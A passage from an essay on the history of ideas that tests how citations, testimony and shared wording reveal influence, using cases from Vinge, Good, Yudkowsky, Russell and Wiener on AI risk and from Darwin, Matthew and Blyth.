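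Cryptomnesia is possible here too. Ulam's tribute appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958, and Vinge, a mathematician, may have read it and forgotten. But the only evidence for this is that he could have seen it. "Singularity" is also an everyday word in mathematics and physics, so it is unsurprising that two mathematicians chose it. Vinge probably did not know the passage in 1982.

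Good's influence on Vinge is harder to establish. In a 2003 interview, Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said "I've discovered" that a statistician named I. J. Good had a paper that does "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". That wording would be odd if the paper had been the source of his own thinking. In the same answer, he said that his first story to sell in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", already touched on the consequences of amplified intelligence. Good's paper came out in 1965 in a technical series on computers, and *Analog* published the story in March 1966, so Vinge would have had to find the paper almost immediately for it to have affected the story.

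However, a note to the 1993 essay complicates this account. Vinge wanted to cite Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He wrote "Help! I can't find the source" in place of the reference, and added that he clearly recalled hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s. If he remembered correctly, at least one of Good's ideas about superior beings had reached him well before 1982. Whoever told him about the rule could also have told him about the intelligence explosion, and he might have remembered that idea but forgotten that it was Good's.

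This is better evidence for cryptomnesia than exists for von Neumann, but it is still weak. The memory was at least twenty-three years old. When Vinge asked for help on the internet, people pointed him to other writers who had proposed laws for dealing with extraterrestrials, so he may have credited Good with someone else's rule.

The idea could also have reached Vinge without Good's name attached. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge described meeting the roboticist Hans Moravec at the 1982 conference. Moravec "already knew all this" and objected only to Vinge's word for it, because he intended to keep pace with rising intelligence and expected the change to look smooth to him. Vinge told nearly the same story in 2012 about an unnamed friend in robotics. The second telling adds little evidence, since people refine anecdotes as they repeat them,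 but the story suggests that some AI researchers already knew the idea before Vinge named it.

Good certainly shaped the 1993 essay, which relies on his words. The claim that Vinge first got the idea of an intelligence explosion from him is much weaker. Vinge's statements suggest that he found the 1965 paper after he had the idea, and the only evidence against them is one uncertain memory, which concerns a different idea.

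### Yudkowsky's first sources

Yudkowsky left an unusually helpful early account of his sources. In September 1998, four days before he turned nineteen, he told the Extropians list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky 1998) that Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* had changed his plans. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular account of scientists with extravagant ambitions. Then he borrowed Vinge's book from a library and read on page 47 that human history would reach a kind of singularity, where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

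In December of that year, Yudkowsky (1998) gave the list his life-changing books in order: *Great Mambo Chicken*, then Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at about fourteen, then Vernor Vinge's *True Names* at sixteen. He was joking when he insisted that everyone had to read them in the correct order, but the dates are consistent with his other statements. He turned sixteen in September 1995. He wrote that he published his essay "Staring into the Singularity" a few months after reading Vinge, and elsewhere he dated its first version to early 1996. So he read Vinge in the last months of 1995 or very early in 1996.

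These statements do well on the four questions. Yudkowsky made them within three years and quoted the sentence that had affected him. Someone trying to impress academics would not pick a science-fiction collection. However, his story resembles a religious conversion, and people who tell such stories tend to make the change sound more sudden than it was. He could look up the page number he gives, but there is no such way to check what he thought when he first read it.

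The first of the posts mentions neither Good nor Wiener. Good appears on 21 December 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *Whose fault are the infinities?*, wrote that Vinge had described the feedback from greater intelligence to faster improvement, "and I.J. Good before that". He was asking the list whether he himself had been the first to take a further step. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs running on the computers then take over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

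2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky gave Good priority for the general idea in the course of staking a possible claim to this extension of it. The remark proves that he knew of Good by the end of 1999. "Before that" is a statement about dates, however, and he didn't say that he had learned anything from Good, or even that he had read him.

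Good became more prominent in Yudkowsky's later work. *What is the source of this Yudkowsky quote?*, a question on LessWrong, traces a passage to his 2008 paper on AI and global risk, in which he writes of "I. J. Good's hypothesized intelligence explosion". A later paper on the same subject has a biographical footnote on Good that includes his birth surname, Gudak. The earlier posts show that Yudkowsky started from Vinge and gave Good more credit as he moved from mailing lists to formal papers. The likely reasons are that he had read more by then and that formal papers need respectable citations. Someone who read only the later papers would probably assume that he had started from Good.

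Good might still have influenced Yudkowsky indirectly, through Vinge. But the page that changed Yudkowsky's life was in *True Names and Other Dangers*, which came out in 1987, six years before the essay in which Vinge quoted Good. If Vinge had not yet found Good's paper, it did not influence that page. Yudkowsky could have met Good's argument soon after reading that page, in the 1993 essay or on the mailing list, and it may have helped him develop the idea, but his interest seems to have begun earlier.

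His fear of AI did not come from page 47 either. He recalled being sure at first that the "Powers", meaning superhuman minds, would be ethical, and that people would therefore survive. By September 1998 he had come to accept that such minds might take people apart for spare atoms simply because it was efficient, even if people posed no threat. He presented this change as the result of thinking more honestly. This is where one would look for a mention of Wiener, who had warned about machines that pursue their goals at people's expense, but the account contains no names of influences at all.

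### When silence is evidence

Silence about a source is stronger evidence against influence when an influenced author would usually have named it. Estimating how often takes a guess about the author's habits. Vinge's 1993 essay lists thirty references, including a private communication, a workshop, the magazine that first serialised *Dune*, and the plea for help with Good. It does not list Wiener, Turing or Butler. If Vinge had knowingly taken something from Wiener, he would probably have listed him, perhaps eight times out of ten, so the omission multiplies the odds of influence by 0.2. A 20% chance of influence would fall to about 5%. In a mailing-list post, where naming sources is optional, the figure might be one time in ten. The factor would then be 0.9, and the same 20% would fall only to 18%.

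Even a careful list can't include a source that its author has forgotten. Vinge remembered Good's name but couldn't find the text. If he had forgotten the name too, he might have presented the Meta-Golden Rule as his own idea, and the missing citation would have looked like evidence that it was original.

Turing's 1948 report shows that a missing citation can mislead historians where citing was not customary. He wrote the report for the laboratory that employed him, and compared machines to a rival species without mentioning Butler. If his later references and his mother's book had not survived, a historian could easily have concluded that he didn't know *Erewhon*, a novel he had apparently loved since his teens.

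Yudkowsky's omission of Wiener from his 1998 list of books that had changed his life falls somewhere between these cases. Such a list leaves out nearly everything a person has read, so the omission is poor evidence that he had never read a book by Wiener. It is much better evidence that Wiener was not his starting point, because he was telling people what his starting point was.

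## Citations and the date of the first citation

Academic authors are supposed to name their sources, and their citations carry dates and can be searched by computer in the millions. But when Stuart Russell cites Norbert Wiener, the citation proves at most that Russell knew of Wiener's work when he wrote that text. It doesn't prove that Russell got the idea from Wiener, since he may have had it years before.

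### The order test

A simple check catches many bad claims of this kind:

1. Find the earliest dated text in which the later author states the idea.
2. Find the earliest dated text in which the same author cites the earlier work. This is the first-citation date.
3. Compare the two. If the idea comes first, the citation doesn't show where it came from. The author may have added the earlier work afterwards, as support or to borrow its authority. If the citation comes first, or arrives together with the idea, influence is still possible but needs other evidence.

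The test works in the case of Darwin and Matthew. Darwin's notebooks contain the beginnings of natural selection in 1838, 22 years before he first mentioned Matthew in print, in April 1860. The *Origin* discussed Matthew's 1831 book from 1861 onward, so a reader who owned only the 1861 edition might well count Matthew among Darwin's sources.

Comparing the date of an idea with the date of the first citation can mislead. Turing compared intelligent machines to a rival species in 1948 and first cited Butler's *Erewhon* in 1950, so this test would suggest that he added Butler later as decoration. Yet he had probably known the novel since his teens. A first citation shows only that the author knew the work by that date, and the earliest text containing an idea shows only that the author had the idea by then. So when the idea appears before the citation, a historian can't use the citation as evidence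 of where the idea came from, but can't conclude that the author reached it independently either.

The date of the first recorded citation can also depend on what the database covers. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, gives an example in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (Garfield, 2004). Merton published a well-known paper on unanticipated consequences in 1936, but the index for the social sciences starts with literature from 1956. Anyone relying on it would find no citations from the paper's first twenty years, however many there were. Merton also reprinted the paper in a later book, so some authors cite the book chapter, and a search for the original article misses those citations.

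Authors often add references after they have done their thinking, even within a single paper. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in papers they had published in 2015. The researchers had found about 58% of the references before the project or early in it, and the other 42% during analysis, writing or peer review, when it was mostly too late to change what the project was about. On a five-point scale of influence, references found during drafting scored about one point lower than those found before the project began.

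### How well citations track influence

If authors cited all their influences and nothing else, the order test would need only accurate dates. They do neither.

The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts measured how much of the earlier work that influences a paper goes uncited. In a 1986 study, which Nicolaisen describes in *Citation Analysis*, they randomly chose 15 papers in the history of genetics, a subject they said they knew well. They read each paper for signs of earlier work it relied on and listed the references it should have had. By their count the 15 papers needed at least 719 references but contained 216, or 30%. The best paper cited 64% of its influences, and the worst had no references. Ten years later the MacRobertses wrote that 30% was typical of the other fields they knew, which included botany, zoology and psychology.

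Fifteen papers is a small sample, and the count of 719 depends on the MacRobertses' judgment about what counts as an influence. They inferred influence by reading the papers and recognizing where things came from, which is risky for the reasons Skinner gave. This method works better for genetics, where an experimental result usually has one source, than it would for a general worry about machines. Their count could be too high, but it could also be too low, because they could not detect influences that left no trace in the text. Even if they overcounted by half, the papers would still have failed to cite more than half of their influences.

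Suppose that an author cites 30% of all influences. A missing citation then multiplies the odds of influence by about 0.7, which would lower a 20% chance to 15%. The drop is much larger for Vinge's carefully referenced 1993 essay. A factor of 0.7 seems a reasonable starting point for an ordinary paper, but it may lower the odds too little for important influences, because authors presumably take more care to cite the works that mattered most to them.

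The opposite fault is perfunctory citation, where an author cites a work that made little or no difference. Nicolaisen reviews several attempts to measure how common it is. Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified 706 references in 30 physics articles and judged 41% of them perfunctory. A similar study of 43 physics articles found 20%. When another researcher asked engineers about their own references, they called 26% nonessential. Teplitskiy and colleagues instead asked respondents how much references had influenced their research choices. Respondents said that 54% had only a minor or very minor influence, where "minor" meant something like an extra sentence in the discussion.

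A citation of a famous old paper is better evidence of influence than a citation of an obscure one, but even the most famous works usually had no major influence on the papers that cite them. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that a reference with a single citation has a 6% chance of having had a major influence on the citing paper, compared with about 16% for a reference with 1,000 citations and about 21% for one with 10,000. These estimates rely on authors' own reports, and authors can be wrong about what shaped a project, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by enough to make citation a reliable sign of major influence.

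A citation does not even prove that the author opened the work. Nicolaisen describes a study of an error in a 1975 textbook, which got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Of 148 later papers that cited both the textbook and the article, 23% repeated the mistake. Their writers had probably copied the reference, whether or not they had also read the article. Historians can use a copied mistake like this to identify the intermediate text an author used.

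Some sociologists think that authors cite mostly to persuade readers. In 1977 Nigel Gilbert argued that authors may cite respected papers "to shine in their reflected glory", even when the papers have little to do with the subject. If that were the main motive, authors with room for only a few references should keep the authoritative ones. But in four areas of science, Henk Moed and Garfield found that shorter reference lists contained a smaller share of authoritative works. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favour the less eminent.

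This is good evidence that most scientists, most of the time, don't cite famous people to borrow their prestige. It is weaker evidence about AI safety in the 2010s. People worried about superintelligence were answering charges of Luddism, so they had more need than molecular biologists to cite eminent thinkers such as Wiener to show that their work was reasonable.

Defenders of citation counts accept many of these faults but reply that they average out. The information scientist Henry Small argued that nobody can rely on one paper's reference list as a complete record of its influences, but that references may still indicate influence statistically, across thousands of papers. He may well be right, but Russell and Wiener are an individual case, and he concedes that reference lists are unreliable for those. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018), in *The mismeasure of science*, complain that people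 have largely brushed their criticisms aside because they want an easy, quantitative method of evaluation.

### Influence that has lost its citation

Researchers sometimes stop citing a work because its ideas have become common knowledge. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, seldom cite Einstein's 1915 paper, since every reader knows whose theory it is.

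Katherine McCain has measured this by looking for papers that use a named concept without citing its originator. In *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation* (McCain, 2011), she studied almost 5,300 records of publications that cited John Nash's papers or used the phrase "Nash Equilibrium". In the most recent decade, 60–70% of each year's credits to Nash used the phrase with no citation. For biologist John Maynard Smith's "evolutionarily stable strategies", the uncited share peaked at 62% in 2002. In *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, McCain found that the uncited share averaged 33% for Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality".

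The figures vary partly because studies use different methods. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, counted 1,040 articles on stable strategies in two ways. When she checked only whether an article's reference list included Maynard Smith, many articles seemed to give no source. When she read the sentences containing the phrase, she found that some of those articles cited somebody else for it, so the share with no source was lower. Part of what looks like obliteration is therefore credit given to a later author.

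The largest study, by Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), reaches a similar result. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, they used machine learning to find 343 topics in physics, each with a characteristic phrase and at least one founding paper. They then counted "hidden citations", which are papers that use the phrase but cite none of the founding papers. On average, a founding paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, though they warn that assigning a topic's hidden citations to individual papers is imprecise. The ratio for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation was 8.8. The chance that a paper using a topic's phrase would also cite a founding paper fell by about 20% over twenty years. For most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the founding paper.

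A researcher who took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Vinge's 1993 essay and cited only Vinge would leave Good uncited, as a physicist who cites only a review leaves the original papers uncited.

Meng and colleagues also found that a paper collects hidden citations only if some phrase refers to it and to almost nothing else. Good's paper has such a phrase, because he coined "intelligence explosion". A historian could search for the phrase and count how often it occurs without his name. Wiener's article has no such phrase. Most people now call the problem he described "value alignment" or something similar, but other people coined those terms. A text that uses them could derive from any of a dozen authors, so a phrase search would not find Wiener's influence if it had been obliterated.

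Obliteration is a dangerous argument because anyone can explain an absence of citations by saying that the work was too influential to need them. The dates should at least fit the argument. When obliteration happens, authors usually cite the work while the idea is new and stop once everyone knows it. If the idea spread first and the citations started later, obliteration is a poor explanation. A better one is that later authors were looking for respectable ancestors.

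### The naturalists who cited Matthew

Mike Sutton, a criminologist, made the most thorough attempt to infer influence from citations, again in Matthew's case. He searched the millions of books Google has scanned for works that mentioned Matthew's *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture* before 1858. Scholars had generally supposed that hardly anyone had noticed the book. In a summary published by Conway Hall, a London institution that hosts public talks, Sutton reports that seven of the authors who cited it were naturalists, and that three of those had important roles in the circle around Darwin and Wallace.

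Sutton (2015), in *On Knowledge Contamination*, concludes that Matthew's idea could have reached Darwin and Wallace through people they knew. John Loudon, who reviewed Matthew's book in 1832, edited work by Edward Blyth, one of Darwin's most prolific informants. Robert Chambers, who cited the book the same year, later wrote *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, a best-seller on evolution that influenced both Darwin and Wallace. He also met Darwin. Prideaux John Selby cited the book many times in 1842 and later edited the journal that published Wallace's 1855 paper on species. Sutton has since accused Darwin of plagiarism in the title of his 2022 book.

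The inference has three steps. First, these men cited the book, so they had read it. Second, since they had read it, they knew its theory of natural selection. Third, they also knew Darwin or his friends, so the theory probably reached Darwin. Sutton and Griffiths state the first step outright when they write that we know certain naturalists read the book "because they cited it".

The fullest reply is a blog post, *Did Darwin plagiarize Matthew?* (2016), which goes through Sutton's list of 25 sources one at a time. It points out that Matthew's book covered a great many subjects, most of them to do with growing trees. For a citation to be evidence that the theory travelled, the person citing the book must have read all of it, understood it, grasped in particular that natural selection could transform species, and passed that on. Very few of the 25 come close:

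- The first five items all come from a single advertisement by Matthew's publishers. The advertisement praises the book for explaining what keeps species the same, which is nearly the opposite of Matthew's theory.
- The piece attributed to Chambers is an extract on how to prune trees for planks, from pages 8 to 14.
- Selby cited Matthew on about 25 pages, and all but one of these citations concern technical matters such as timber quality and planting. In the exception, he disagrees with Matthew about why pines grow on poor soil, and seems to have missed the point about competition between trees.
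- An American official, Levi Woodbury, misspelled Matthew's name and gave a page number that doesn't match the subject, so he may never have seen the book.

Only Loudon passes this test. He told his readers that the appendix dealt with "the origin of species and varieties", and he thought Matthew might have something original to say on the subject. Even he seems never to have mentioned the appendix again, although he kept citing Matthew on trees.

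The reply is too strict in one respect. Sutton points out that Matthew's ideas on selection were not confined to the appendix, and quotes a passage from pages 106–108 that contrasts selection by breeders with selection by nature. A reader could therefore have picked up part of the theory without finishing the book. Someone who cited the book for its advice on pruning may also have told others about the appendix. The citations about trees are very weak evidence that the theory spread, but they do not rule it out.

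Sutton's case seems strong largely because his list offers so many routes to Darwin. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who cited the book had a 5% chance of carrying the theory to Darwin, independently of the others. With 25 such people, the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. With only Loudon, it is 5%. Reading what the citations were about rules out most of these routes, and the rest are not independent, because these people knew one another and read one another's magazines.

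Sutton did establish from Loudon's review that Darwin was wrong to suppose that no other naturalist had heard of Matthew's views. Sutton also notes that Darwin read a large work by Loudon on trees and shrubs that lists Matthew's book among its sources. Darwin may have seen the title years before 1860, but a title about naval timber would not have told him how species originate. According to *Patrick Matthew* (2022), the cognitive scientist Geoff Cole also rejected the argument from early citations in his review of Sutton's 2022 book. Darwin is still very unlikely to have got the theory from Matthew.

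### When Russell began to cite Wiener

Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in May 1960. In its most quoted sentence, he wrote that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere with it effectively, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

AI researchers noticed Wiener's warning immediately. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. The first citation by an AI researcher therefore dates from 1960, and the warning could have circulated in the field by word of mouth for decades before Russell wrote about it.

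Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is useful here because it has appeared in four editions over 25 years. The 1995 edition ends by asking what would happen if AI succeeded, a much broader question than Wiener's. Later editions credit Wiener as the founder of cybernetics and cite his 1948 book on it as part of the history of control theory. A search of the textbook would therefore find Wiener's name, but a citation of his work on feedback and control doesn't show that Russell knew Wiener's warning about purposes. Treating it as evidence that he did would be the same mistake as counting Selby's remarks on timber.

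The third edition, from 2009, does contain the idea of a misspecified goal. Russell and Norvig imagine a machine told to minimize human suffering. People always find some way to suffer, so the machine's best plan is to end the human race. In the surrounding discussion they cite two papers from 2008, Yudkowsky's on AI and global risk and one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing machine could be dangerous if it was capable enough. They also mention Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. They don't mention Wiener's article in this discussion.

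Russell restated the problem under his own name in November 2014, in a short essay for the website Edge. He wrote that a machine's objective might not match human values, and that a capable machine would then give people exactly what they had asked for. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark named Wiener as an ally in their reply to the charge of Luddism. By June 2016, Russell was quoting Wiener's 1960 article itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, opens with Wiener's sentence about purposes and credits Wiener with one of the earliest explanations of the problem. *Human Compatible* quotes the sentence again in 2019.

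By these dates, Russell put his name to the idea about seven years before he quoted Wiener's version of it, so the 2016 citation doesn't show that the idea came from Wiener. It describes Wiener's version as "one of the earliest explanations", which is only a claim about priority.

This could be wrong in a few ways. Norvig may have written the 2009 passage, in which case Russell's first statement could be as late as 2014, which would shrink the gap to two years. Russell could have read the article as a student and not thought to cite it. He could also have met the warning elsewhere in Wiener's work. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes a sentence from Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* about a learning machine that, like a genie, is not obliged to make the decisions people would have made. The book first came out in 1950, and a search for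 citations of the 1960 article would miss anyone who had learned the point from the book.

Still, one would expect a large textbook with a very long bibliography to cite Wiener's article if its authors had been thinking of it, and its 2009 discussion of this exact problem refers instead to Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Minsky. Russell probably came to the problem through recent discussions and his own work on machines that pursue objectives, and took up Wiener's article when he was looking for the best way to explain the problem.

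After that, Wiener did influence how Russell put the argument. Russell took the title of his 2019 essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's wording. But the occasion partly explains the reference. The essay appeared in the same collection as Pinker's, and all the contributors were responding to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, so they were more or less expected to mention him. Pinker also says that Wiener "adumbrated" the value-alignment problem, but then dismisses the modern versions of that problem as "self-refuting". A later bibliometric study could easily count both men as authors influenced by Wiener's warning.

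### When three authors began to cite Good

The result is different for Good's 1965 paper in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In the second edition, from 2003, they introduced the intelligence explosion by quoting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the argument that follows from it, so they weren't adding a citation to an idea they had already stated themselves. But they discussed Vinge's 1993 essay in the same place, so they may have found Good through Vinge.

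Bostrom wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build still better ones. He had cited Good by 2005, when *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quoted Good's 1965 argument and suggested that Good was perhaps the first to state it clearly. Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay on the singularity in late 1996 and mentioned Good on the Extropians mailing list in December 1999.

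| Later author | Earlier work | States the idea by | Cites the work by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Wiener 1960 | 2009 (with Norvig), 2014 (alone) | 2016 |
| Russell and Norvig | Good 1965 | 2003 | 2003 |
| Bostrom | Good 1965 | 1998 | 2005 |
| Yudkowsky | Good 1965 | 1996 | 1999 |

Each date in the table is the latest possible date of the first citation, since an earlier footnote or lecture slide could still turn up. Bostrom's date of 2005 is the most likely to move earlier, because he wrote a great deal between 1998 and 2005. Yudkowsky's row is the most certain, since he said at the time that his starting point was Vinge. Bostrom's 2005 remark about Good appears in a history of the subject, where an author would be expected to list predecessors whether or not he had learned anything from them.

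Good may still have influenced Bostrom or Yudkowsky, since his argument could have reached them through other people. But the table shows that neither man's citation of Good can be used as evidence of that influence.

### Counting old references across a whole field

The dates for individual authors could be compared with dates for AI safety as a whole, using a method that Marx, Bornmann and colleagues (2013) describe in *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy*. They collect the papers in a field and count the references in them by the year the cited work came out. Most old years get few references. A year with far more than its neighbours forms a peak, usually because of one or two works that the field still cites. They tried the method on research into graphene and solar cells, and Bornmann, Haunschild and Leydesdorff (2017), in *Reference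 Publication Year Spectroscopy (RPYS) of Eugene Garfield's publications*, used it to look for the historical roots of a single author's work.

Suppose a collection of AI safety papers contained 4 references to works from 1963, 5 from 1964, 31 from 1965, 6 from 1966 and 4 from 1967. The median of these five counts is 5, so the count for 1965 is 26 above the median. The researcher would then look up the 31 references and probably find that most were to Good. A peak at 1960 might come from references to Wiener, or to a mathematical paper on control unrelated to his warning.

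Such a peak would show that the field cites Good now, which is evidence about its canon. To learn when the field began citing him, one would have to sort the same references by the year of the citing paper. If papers from before about 2005 rarely cited Good and later ones cited him constantly, that would suggest the field adopted him as a precursor after it had formed.

Recent bibliometric work on AI safety has mostly addressed other questions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) charts the number of publications per year, which has grown since 2016, and their most common terms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers and avoids citations because they are a noisy sign of how people receive one another's ideas. Co-authorship is a sensible measure of collaboration among living people, but it can't be used to trace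 the influence of Wiener, who died in 1964.

A citation study of the field would also run into Garfield's problem with the missing twenty years. Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists and personal websites, which citation databases don't normally cover. Yudkowsky mentioned Good in an email in December 1999, but a database would probably miss it and date his first citation of Good to 2008.

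## Similar wording and common sources

When an author cites nobody, historians may still be able to identify sources by comparing the wording with earlier texts, passage by passage. Most of the matches they find are very weak evidence of influence. If two authors both write that machines may escape human control, the later one could have got the idea from the earlier one, from hundreds of other people, or by thinking of it independently. But if both describe a bottle factory that ruins its owner because nobody stopped production six months earlier, the later author has almost certainly read Wiener, or someone who had read him.

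A shared mistake is even better evidence than an odd example, because the facts can't explain why two people are wrong in the same way. Some mapmakers have added streets that don't exist to their maps, because a rival who prints the same street has almost certainly copied it.

### How textual critics use mistakes

Textual critics, who reconstruct old books from surviving copies, have worked out this reasoning most carefully. Most ancient books survive only as copies of copies, and every scribe made mistakes. If two manuscripts agree on the correct wording, a critic learns nothing about how they are related, since both scribes may have kept what the author wrote. If both leave out the same line, probably either one descends from the other or both descend from a copy that was missing it.

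The mistake has to be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently. Scribes often jumped from a word to the same word a line or two below, so two of them could easily leave out the same passage. The mistake also has to be hard to repair, because a sensible scribe will correct an obvious misspelling and remove the evidence.

Mistakes can also show whether one writer copied another or both used a common source. Suppose manuscripts A and B both lack line 12, which every other copy has. A also lacks line 30, and B also lacks line 45. Neither scribe can have copied only from the other's manuscript, because each manuscript has a line that the other lacks. Both scribes probably used a third manuscript, now lost, that lacked only line 12.

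Historians of ideas can similarly ask whether the later author repeats anything that the earlier author added. If everything the two authors share was already in older books, a common source explains the match as well as borrowing does. But the test is less reliable for authors than for scribes, because a scribe tries to copy everything, while an author may take only one idea from a book.

### Darwin, Blyth and "inosculate"

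The anthropologist Loren Eiseley argued from parallel passages that Darwin had used papers by the English zoologist Edward Blyth without acknowledgment. *Charles Darwin, Edward Blyth, and the Theory of Natural Selection* (Eiseley and Grote, 1959) contains his argument and an old memoir of Blyth by Arthur Grote.

In 1835, Blyth described the struggle for existence, the inheritance of small variations and the survival of the best-adapted animals in the *Magazine of Natural History*. But he thought this process kept species as they were by removing the poorly adapted ones among their members. In a second article, in 1837, he asked whether many supposed species might have descended from a common parentage. He answered no, arguing that living species would shade into one another if this were true, and they don't.

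Darwin certainly read the magazine. In Peru in July 1835 he made a note about its articles on whether carrion crows and similar birds can smell. Eiseley noticed that "inosculate", meaning to adjoin or pass into, appears twice in one paragraph of a Darwin notebook. Eiseley dated the notebook to 1836, the year Blyth also used the word. He called it a rare and odd word "not hitherto current in Darwin's vocabulary", and took it as a sign that Darwin had been reading Blyth.

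Darwin, however, had used the word "inosculate" himself. In *To J. S. Henslow*, a letter sent from Montevideo in late 1832, he described a bird that looked like a mixture of lark, pigeon and snipe, and joked that "Mr Mac Leay himself never imagined such an inosculating creature". William Sharp Macleay was the zoologist behind the quinarian system, which sorted animals into groups of five, drawn as touching circles. "Inosculate" was the system's technical term for the way the circles touched. Stephen Jay Gould, reviewing a posthumous collection of Eiseley's essays in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the system was much discussed at the time and that Blyth had used the word in an article attacking it. Henslow included Darwin's joke in a pamphlet of extracts from his letters in 1835, so by Eiseley's reasoning one could argue that Blyth got the word from Darwin.

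Eiseley had overestimated how rare "inosculate" was among people interested in classification. Suppose a naturalist who borrowed from Blyth would pick up the word half the time. The match would then multiply the odds of borrowing by 50 if one in a hundred other naturalists used the word, but by only 2 if a quarter of the people interested in classification did. Once we know that Darwin was using it in 1832, the factor is close to 1, because he didn't need to get it from Blyth.

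The parallel passages are harder to dismiss, but several have an obvious common source. Blyth quoted the phrase "grouse are brown heather", and Darwin wrote of "the red grouse the colour of heather". Eiseley himself reports that Blyth was quoting a book on British birds by Robert Mudie. Darwin could have read the same book or seen the bird's colour for himself. Both men also wrote that the ptarmigan, another bird, is white in winter, a fact they could have learned independently.

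Eiseley's best parallel between Blyth and Darwin is a list of abnormal animals. In 1835 Blyth mentioned Ancon sheep, a short-legged American breed, followed by "donkey-footed swine", tailless cats and rumpless fowls. Darwin's private essay of 1844 also mentions Ancon sheep, rumpless fowls and tailless cats close together. Eiseley thought it almost impossible that the same animals had appeared in "the same approximate order" by chance. But in his own summary of Darwin's list, the fowls come before the cats, the reverse of Blyth's order. Naturalists had also known about the sheep since a report to the Royal Society in 1813, so anyone collecting examples of sudden changes in livestock was likely to include them.

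Long texts on the same subject can produce a long list of parallels without any borrowing. Eiseley compared three long papers by Blyth with nearly everything Darwin wrote on species. Suppose that Blyth's papers contained 200 facts and examples, and that any naturalist who wrote at length on the same subject had a 5% chance of repeating each one. Such a naturalist would repeat ten of them, on average, without borrowing from Blyth. Eiseley found roughly that many. He concluded that their cumulative effect was "unexplainable by chance", even after making some allowance for the use of the same sources. But even if chance is an unlikely explanation, Darwin could have taken the shared material from books that both men had read, such as Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, rather than from Blyth.

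Much better evidence that Darwin knew Blyth's work soon turned up. Eiseley (1965), in *Darwin, Coleridge, and the Theory of Unconscious Creation*, reported that Darwin's copy of the 1837 article has notes in his handwriting. Darwin also referred to the article in his second notebook on species, which he filled in the first half of 1838, some months before he read Malthus. He had at least heard of Blyth by then. Basu (2017), in *Edward Blyth and the Asiatic Society*, describes a letter of February 1838 in which a keeper at the British Museum asked Darwin about an assistant's manners because Blyth had complained about the assistant.

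So Darwin read Blyth early enough to have learned something from him, but it is less clear what he learned. Gould argued that creationists commonly saw selection as a force that preserves species, so Darwin didn't particularly need Blyth to find that idea. Darwin's own step was to treat selection as a force that changes species. Blyth had briefly considered something like this in 1837, and Eiseley thought that hint was enough for a mind like Darwin's. It may have been, but the main thing Darwin could have learned from it was that species have common ancestors, and he already believed that by 1838.

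Eiseley also found it suspicious that Darwin, who cited Blyth constantly on other subjects, never cited these papers. A missing citation is normally evidence against influence, and is evidence for it only if Darwin was hiding something. Schwartz (1974), in *Charles Darwin's debt to Malthus and Edward Blyth*, rejects the charge of plagiarism, partly because Blyth stayed on good terms with Darwin and kept sending him information after Darwin left Blyth out of his list of predecessors. This is decent evidence of Darwin's honesty, but Blyth may have stayed friendly because he didn't think his papers contained Darwin's theory.

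McKinney takes a middle view in *Blyth, Edward*. He reports that Darwin marked Blyth's articles heavily and that Blyth recommended them to him in 1855. He thinks Blyth influenced Darwin more than most scholars had recognised, but adds that nobody had established exactly when Darwin first read the articles or what interested him in them. On the present evidence, Darwin may well have taken some examples from Blyth, such as the odd livestock. The case that Darwin took natural selection from Blyth is weak, and the word "inosculate" does not strengthen it.

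### Wishes that go wrong

Wiener liked to explain misspecified goals with old stories. In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* he used Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in factory machinery, and the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who frees a murderous genie from a bottle. Wiener's moral was that magic grants literally what people ask for, "not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to do the same.

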